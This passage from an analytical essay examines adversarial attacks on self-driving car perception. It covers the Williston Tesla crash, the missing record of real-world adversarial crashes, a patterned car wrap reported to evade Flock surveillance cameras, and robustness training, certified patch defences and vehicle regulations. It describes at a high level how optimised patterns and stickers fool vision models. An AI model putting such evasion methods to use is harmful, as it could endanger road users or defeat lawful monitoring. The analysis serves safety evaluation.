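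The invented chain of probabilities for a stop sign set N, the chance that the driver and backup fail to intervene, at one in ten. One operator's behavior isn't enough to improve that estimate, but a third of the drive is a long time for nobody to be watching. The NTSB also cites research showing that the less often an automated system fails, the less well people monitor it. If so, N will tend to rise as the technology improves.

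### Williston: two sensors with the same gap

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, in clear weather, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove at 74 mph under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across its path near Williston. The Tesla's driver died. The NTSB found no sign that the car had detected the truck. The car gave no collision warning, and neither Autopilot nor AEB applied the brakes.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the regulator's report on its investigation, estimated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The car covered about 230 metres in that time, and hard braking at 6 m/s² would have stopped it in 91 metres. The driver's last action was to raise the cruise speed, nearly two minutes before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car had sensed his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

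The Tesla's AEB followed the both-agree rule, braking only if its camera and radar agreed. According to NHTSA, the camera's software classified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their rears, so it would not recognise the side of a trailer. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was not.

So the either-sensor rule might not have helped. A camera and a radar work on different physical principles, but the designers had prepared both for the same kind of collision, with a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The rule missed only 0.5% of hazards in the earlier calculation because the two sensors' errors were independent, whereas both sensors may miss a trailer crossing the road every time.

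NHTSA found no defect, because the car had worked as designed. In cars up to model year 2016, none of the manufacturers it contacted had designed automatic emergency braking (AEB) to brake for crossing traffic. US and UN rules still don't require it. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target.

A separate NTSB report describes a later crash in which a Tesla Model 3 hit the side of another semitrailer that was crossing US 441. This weakness appeared without an attacker searching for it, and a person could exploit it using only a truck.

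### Has an adversarial pattern ever caused a crash?

There appears to be no public report of a crash caused by an adversarial pattern on a road. Two web searches in December 2026 found none, nor did a search of recent news or one of research papers. One of the web searches was aimed at the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The searches did not cover regulators' crash data.

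The AI Incident Database does contain well-known attacks on cars, but these were demonstrations. One report describes McAfee's test with the 35 mph sign, and another is IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). The database once listed Tencent's false lane as a separate incident, titled *Tesla Autopilot’s Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*. The editors have since downgraded it to an "issue" because it doesn't meet their current criteria.

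*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) found the same gap well beyond road vehicles. It reports that, after a decade of research, there was a "striking absence" of documented cases in which someone had used optimised adversarial examples to cause harm in a working product. People who try to fool vision systems usually use something much simpler, such as a mask.

How much this absence proves depends on how likely people are to recognise such a crash. Somebody would have to find the pattern, suspect that it had fooled the car and say so publicly. At Williston, investigators recovered pictures from the Tesla's camera, but none showed the crash. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, but not the car's failure to detect the truck. If a sticker had fooled the car, an ordinary police report might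 well have recorded only an inattentive driver.

Suppose each crash of this kind has a chance q of leading to a public report, independently of the others. The chance that n crashes all go unreported is then

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each crash caused by an adversarial pattern had a 50% chance of being reported, there would be only a 3% chance that five such crashes all went unreported. If the chance of being reported were 10%, there would be a 5% chance that even 28 crashes all went unreported. Nobody knows the true reporting rate, but the absence of reports is good evidence that adversarial patterns are not a common cause of crashes, and much weaker evidence that they have never caused one.

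The crash record also can't show what would happen if more people tried these attacks. There may have been no crashes because published patterns seldom transfer to production cars, because few cars brake for signs on their own, or because hardly anyone has wanted to cause a crash this way. Better patterns could transfer more often, and as automation increases, more cars will brake for signs on their own.

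*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) takes the objection to pixel-level attacks on cars and applies it to machine learning in general. Researchers often assume that an attacker has direct access to the model, but anyone with that access has already found a more serious security problem, such as a weak password or a data leak. The criticism applies less well to stickers, which need no access to the car.

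### Cheaper ways to interfere with a car

Gilmer and colleagues argued that an attacker would find it easier to knock a stop sign down than to fool a car with a sticker. An optimised sticker takes expertise and may not fool the car it is meant for, whereas knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on the errors a model already makes. On the road, that could mean finding a place where cars already misread a sign.

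The 2023 protests against robotaxis in San Francisco fit this argument. Protesters stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars weren't necessarily making an error, since a car should stay where it is when it detects an object right in front of it. A more accurate camera model would therefore not have got them moving again.

Jason Carr, who makes online videos, got Waymo's cars to stop in Arizona by wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an AI-generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. The monitor classed this as a hazard because it could have led to harm but had not. Six years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had written that self-driving cars would have to cope with such shirts, and had found many shops selling them.

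Uber's records also show that attackers rarely targeted perception. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. Only two of the 37 were deliberate attacks, and in both a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car.

All of these tricks stop a car or damage a stationary one. They are a nuisance and could block an ambulance, but they are less likely to kill someone than making a moving car miss a stop sign. The robotaxi record is therefore better evidence of what pranksters and protesters do than of what someone who wanted a fatal crash would do.

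### When a pattern would be worth the trouble

Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtle attacks last longer, and this advantage could be large. Local drivers may report a missing stop sign within hours, while a few stickers can pass for ordinary vandalism. If the stickers fool one passing car in fifteen, close to the overall success rate in the test on four production cars, they must stay up fifteen times as long as a sign stays missing to affect the same number of cars. Stickers that stay up for a month would then affect as many cars as a sign that is missing for two days.

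The two methods also endanger different people. Removing a sign affects human drivers as well, so it suits an attacker who wants any crash. A pattern that leaves the sign readable to people affects only vehicles that rely on a susceptible model. It would suit someone who wanted to discredit one carmaker or stop one company's robotaxis, and removing the sign would not achieve either aim. Nobody is known to have tried this.

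Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, took a different view in one section. He argued that, for security, the total number of errors a model makes is usually less important than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. For example, in a fleet of cars with the same cameras and software, a pattern that fools one car will probably fool the next if the light and approach are similar. Human errors are less predictable in this way, since one driver missing a stop sign is little evidence that the next driver will miss it too.

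The road tests support him on this point. Harman's successful signs worked on almost every lap, and the two patterns that hid stop signs from a production car did so in all three runs. The maker can also correct a weakness shared by all its cars with one software update, but it has to find out about the problem first, and a discreet pattern takes longer to discover.

Another reply is that searching for adversarial patterns reveals errors that would eventually happen anyway. The fences that can mislead stereo cameras and the Burger King sign that a Tesla mistook for a stop sign are some evidence for this.

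The Tempe and Williston crashes show the limits of this reply. Uber's software handled a change of label badly, and Tesla's AEB was not designed for crossing traffic. Testing a camera model with small pixel changes would have revealed neither weakness. A test that deliberately switched labels while the simulated car was moving might well have exposed the problem at Uber. The reply therefore supports disrupting the whole system and watching what the car does more than it supports attacking the detector alone.

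*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks*, a forum post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, suggests that small perturbations attract so much research partly because they are easy to study and the results are fun to read. One short equation defines them, and studying them requires no knowledge of the application. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether the weakness these papers study is dangerous.

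### The car wrap that hides from surveillance cameras

In August 2026, cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen used an adversarial pattern on a car for a practical purpose, to protect privacy. Working with the car channel Donut Media at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a brightly patterned wrap and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose products read number plates and identify vehicles for police and other customers. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective."

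Swearingen had spent about a year developing the patterns. A program generates one, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it if the software still recognises the object underneath. He says that after about 31 million tests, the program has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including some used in systems associated with Flock. The wrapped car still appears in the camera's footage, but the software is supposed not to flag it as a car.

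The evidence that the wrap works on a real Flock camera is thin. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* notes that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. One test can't give a success rate. A useful experiment would drive the same Yaris past the camera many times with the wrap, without it, and with a plain wrap of similar colours. The plain squares that D'Urso and colleagues stuck on a stop sign show why the plain wrap is needed as a control.

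Even so, Swearingen has an easier task than someone trying to make a car run a stop sign. A roadside camera is fixed and views passing cars from a limited range of distances and angles. The wrap can cover most of the car, a much larger area than a sticker on a sign. The camera's software alone determines whether a vehicle is logged, with no radar to correct a miss and no driver to take over. Almost nothing after E in the earlier stop-sign chain applies here.

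The car's owner also has a reason to use the wrap every day, and Swearingen calls his project a way to "opt out of being tracked". A criminal could have the same motive.

Gilmer and colleagues found altered number plates unconvincing as a way to avoid traffic fines. If a speed camera misreads a plate, a person may check the photograph, so an attacker would do better to use a spray or a cover that defeats human reviewers too. Flock's cameras are different because police search the records that the software creates, and if it creates no record of a car, nobody may have a reason to look at the footage. But Gilmer and colleagues' point about simple methods still applies. Carscoops mentions a clear sticker that left a number plate readable to people while confusing the software, and it is far less conspicuous than a car covered in bright shapes.

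A driver who wants to cross a city without being recorded has to evade every camera, just as an attacker hiding a sign from a car with sign memory has to prevent even one detection. If the wrap defeats each camera 90% of the time, independently, the chance of passing 20 cameras undetected is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The wrap would still reduce the average number of records of the trip from 20 to about two.

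The wrap could also create a road hazard that its maker did not intend. A pattern that hides a car from many different detectors may also hide it from the camera of the car behind. Radar would still detect the Yaris, but the car behind might brake late or not at all if it has no radar, or if its AEB needs the camera to confirm what the radar has found. Swearingen's reported test involved a surveillance camera, so it is unknown whether his wrap has this effect on any production car.

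## Would a camera model that resists perturbations make the vehicle safer?

A carmaker worried about altered signs or patches can make the camera model harder to fool, or add checks around it that limit the damage when it is wrong. Progress on the model is easy to measure, but the measurements cover its outputs for single images, not how the vehicle behaves.

### What a robustness score covers

A model's robustness score is the share of images it still labels correctly under the attacks testers tried, so a better attack may lower it. A certificate proves that no change to a given image within a set limit can alter the model's output. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate, so no attack within the limit can push accuracy on the full test set below that share.

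Both numbers hold only for the chosen limit. One network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), trained on a mix of limits, labelled 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 67% when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255, and to 43% at 8/255.

Suppose a model correctly classified every photograph in a set of stop-sign images, even when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A black sticker on a white letter can change a pixel value by 255, about 32 times that limit, so the result doesn't cover stickers. It doesn't cover a car's whole approach to a sign either, because a moving car records new images, and in some of them the sign may be too small or too badly lit for the model to recognise even without an attack. If the model recognised the sign in every frame but only within the last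 10 metres, a car travelling at 30 mph would still run it, because hard braking from that speed takes about 15 metres.

### Training a model on attacks

The most widely studied way to raise a robustness score is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered by the most damaging permitted changes.

A model trained to resist perturbations is usually worse at classifying ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 17.5 for the harder CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. Under attack, they labelled an average of 53%, 32% and 47% of images correctly, respectively, while an ordinary model typically gets almost none right.

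On ImageNet, making models resist perturbations changed their accuracy by anywhere from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4, so losing accuracy isn't inevitable. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and none was built to read road signs, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how much accuracy a carmaker would lose today.

### Proving that a small patch can't change the answer

Patches need a different kind of certificate, one that covers any change of colours within a limited area. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, provides one by covering parts of the image with a set of square masks. The masks are large enough and close enough together that at least one completely hides a patch of the permitted size, wherever the attacker puts it.

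The defence runs the classifier once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to each masked image that gave a minority answer. A wrong answer that depends on the patch should change once the second mask hides the patch, while the right answer should stay the same under every second mask. The defence certifies an image if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks.

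According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of German sign images with a normally trained network. A mask in the middle of a sign can hide the digits, and without them a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. With a smaller network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images.

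Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on masked images, so it learned to use whatever remained visible. The table shows the share of 2,000 test images that each version of the larger network got right.

| | Ordinary network, no defence | Ordinary network with PatchCleanser | Network trained on masks, with PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 99.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial patch | 76.6% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
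| Certified against any permitted patch | None | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The new training makes the defence far better, but errors on unaltered signs rise from 0.8% to 6.3%, nearly eight times as many. Whether that is worthwhile depends on p, the share of sign images that contain a patch. The defended and undefended networks make equally many errors when

0.8(1 − p) + 23.4p = 6.3(1 − p) + 14.3p,

which gives p = 0.38. More than a third of all sign images would need a patch before the defence reduced the total number of errors. These attacks were not the strongest possible, since each patch went in a random place. But even if a patch always fooled the undefended network and the defended one got only its certified 60% right, the break-even share would be about 8%. On real roads the share is presumably close to zero.

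This calculation favours the undefended network because it treats all errors as equally harmful. An attacker can choose the junction where an error is most dangerous. Ordinary misreadings may last only a frame or two, but they affect every car on every drive.

The guarantee also covers only one square patch, with sides about 16% of the picture's width, or 12 centimetres if the picture shows an area 75 centimetres across. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would fit within that, but a poster or two stickers at opposite edges of a sign would not. *CertMask* (2025), a newer defence of this kind, also covers patches only up to 3% of the image. The classifier works on a picture already cropped to the sign, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that stop the detector from finding the sign.

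Other defences search for a patch and erase it, but they offer no guarantee. In simulated driving scenes, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) found that two of these defences removed noisy-looking patches cleanly but missed a camouflage pattern that resembled a mosaic. One of them also blotted out so much of the image that the vehicle became harder to detect.

### Hardened models in a simulated car

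Few studies seem to have tested how a hardened model drives, even in simulation. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) hardened two research models, UniAD and VAD, that plan a path from camera images, and connected them to a car in the CARLA simulator. The attack added one fixed noise pattern to every camera image, so an attacker would need access to the car's electronics. The paper scored driving from 0 to 100, with lower scores for collisions, traffic violations and unfinished routes.

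| | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | Hardened model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, driving score | 39.4 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| UniAD, success in emergency braking | 14.5% | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| VAD, driving score | 37.7 | 25.6 | 35.4 |
| VAD, success in emergency braking | 14.5% | 0% | 11.8% |

Hardening seems to have helped VAD a great deal, but the paper's text gives the hardened model's driving score as 26.9 instead of 35.4, which would mean almost no improvement. The hardened UniAD braked successfully under attack nearly twice as often as the ordinary UniAD did without an attack, which suggests noise or a mistake more than a benefit of hardening. The ordinary models also performed poorly without an attack, failing about six out of seven emergency-braking tests.

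The study reports no closed-loop results for the hardened models without an attack, although a real car would spend nearly all its time driving under those conditions. Tests on recorded drives suggest that hardening could make normal driving much worse. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took over the next three seconds.

| | No attack | Strongest attack |
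|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD, hardened | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, ordinary | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD, hardened | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

For UniAD, this trade-off looks worthwhile if attacks are at all common. VAD became 35 centimetres less accurate in ordinary driving but only 11 centimetres more accurate under attack. A path that differs from a human's isn't necessarily dangerous, so these distances can't be converted into a number of crashes. The study reports no separate count of collisions.

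### Checks outside the model

Designers can also assume that the camera model will sometimes be wrong and have the car check for errors. Comparing the camera with another sensor works well when that sensor measures the same thing and the car can act on its reading alone, as with the independent distance sensor in the simulations by Chen and colleagues. For traffic signs, the car can only compare the camera's output with a map or with its earlier observations.

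Checking consistency over time doesn't require a second type of sensor. *AD²* describes a small network that compares three overlapping camera views at two successive moments to detect images that don't fit together. The network correctly classified all 4,450 test frames as normal or as one of three kinds of attack: blur, faint ghost objects added to the pixels, or coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference.

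That perfect result is weak evidence that the network would detect new attacks, because the researchers had trained it on the same three kinds. A printed patch might be especially hard to detect this way because it is a real object, so it appears in the right place in every camera and moves as it should between frames. Checking the model's answers may work better than checking the images. For instance, an earlier detector that *AD²* cites flags an object labelled as a person if it moves like a car. A pattern that produces the same plausible wrong answer in every frame would also pass that check.

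False alarms are another difficulty. The network raised none on 1,780 normal frames, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence). At 20 frames per second, or 72,000 an hour, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of them, but the car would react more slowly.

With that many alarms, the response has to be mild. Suppose a car at 50 km/h eases off at 1 m/s² for two seconds whenever its sources disagree. Slowing first cuts its stopping distance under hard braking from 16.1 to 11.8 metres. If the alarm was false, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds loses only 3 metres of the gap. An attacker could use this rule to slow every passing car, but that is much less dangerous than making them stop. *AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, and leaves testing it to future work.

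The same paper offers some evidence on cautious driving. It tested attacks on two driving programs in CARLA, Transfuser and Interfuser, of which only Interfuser has a safety controller that can restrict the planned action. With ghost objects in every frame, at a limit of 8/255, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 5.4 and Interfuser's from 74 to 50. Each offence multiplies the score by a fixed factor for its type, so the offences can be inferred from the score. Transfuser's 5.4 corresponds to five collisions with vehicles and one red light violation, and Interfuser's 50 to one collision with a pedestrian.

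The safety controller may have prevented several crashes, but not the one most likely to kill somebody. When the attack blurred every frame, both programs' scores fell below 2. Even without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously, moving slowly and stopping needlessly, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. These results come from a single 1.1-kilometre route, and they are erratic. Under one kind of interference, Interfuser scored 100, which was better than its score with no attack. The two programs also differ in other ways, so the controller may not explain the whole gap.

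### When it makes sense to test the model alone

Model-level tests are easy to run. Saxena and colleagues certified 2,000 sign images with 666 runs of the network per image, or 1.3 million in all. A student can do that on a rented graphics processor. By contrast, the simulator study by Wang and colleagues had ten approaches per speed. Anyone can repeat a model-level test on the same images and get nearly the same result, and a supplier can run it before the car exists. The test can also quickly show whether a software update has made the model worse, though a small difference in score does not necessarily mean a difference in safety.

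The case for a more robust camera model is strongest where nothing after the model can correct its errors. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks models that turn camera images directly into a driving path, so a wrong output becomes a wrong manoeuvre. Their planned paths led to collisions in 38.4% of cases under a pixel-level attack and 13.6% with a fixed patch in the scene. On one recorded drive, the patch doubled the collision rate of two models from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a random pattern left it unchanged. The reported rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, so that drive probably supplied only about a dozen scenes. The attacks clearly did more than random patterns, but even for these models, the pixel-level attack led to collisions nearly three times as often as the patch, which someone might put on a real road.

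A camera model's score for resisting perturbations is a poor guide to the safety of a car that also has trackers, sign memory and radar. One attack fooled a detector in 71% of frames but never made the simulated car run a stop sign. Cars can also be fooled without an optimised pattern, as when a projected pedestrian made a Tesla brake. A developer who focuses on raising that score may accept a higher rate of ordinary errors.

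It seems more sensible to use model-level attacks to find candidates for tests of the whole car. The *MetAdv* platform (2025) includes ten physical attacks for such tests, runs them in CARLA, and can pass the control commands to a physical vehicle. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* scores patches by lane violations and by how much of its route the car completes.

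### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules for much of the world outside the US, requires a carmaker to assess the cybersecurity risks to each type of vehicle, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. The approval authority must then run its own sample of tests on a vehicle, focusing on the risks the assessment rated high.

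The regulation never mentions adversarial inputs, cameras or AI. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and the listed remedy is to prevent unauthorised access. That remedy doesn't stop someone from putting a sticker on a public road sign, because they don't need access to the car. The regulation also suggests comparing data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors. Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include stickers, but a carmaker that rates them as a low risk may never have its vehicles tested against them.

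ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't recognise an overturned truck. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard calls for verification and validation of driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, note that the standard doesn't explicitly mention neural networks.

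ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI parts of a vehicle and works alongside ISO 21448. Pavlitska and colleagues report that it addresses lack of robustness directly and recommends robustness testing and redundancy. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive the AI's safety requirements partly from a definition of the inputs it should handle. The requirements may therefore cover altered signs only if the developer included them in that definition. The American standard UL 4600 does name adversarial weaknesses, and it requires a rigorous argument for every safety claim.

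The most explicit requirement is in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which says high-risk AI systems must have measures against inputs designed to cause model mistakes, which it calls adversarial examples. Pavlitska and colleagues count autonomous driving among the high-risk uses, but the Act as adopted in 2024 doesn't apply Article 15 directly to vehicles under EU type-approval law. It only requires EU lawmakers to take the article's requirements into account when they write further rules for those vehicles.

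| Document | Adversarial inputs | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Not named, but lists manipulated sensor data | Authority tests a vehicle's security measures by sampling |
| ISO 21448 | Not named | Validation of the driving function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covers lack of robustness | Recommends robustness tests of the AI |
| UL 4600 | Named | Requires evidence for safety claims |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named | No vehicle test, and no direct force for type-approved vehicles |

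None of these specifically requires a carmaker to drive a car towards an adversarial pattern and record how the car responds, and the performance standards for automatic emergency braking don't either.
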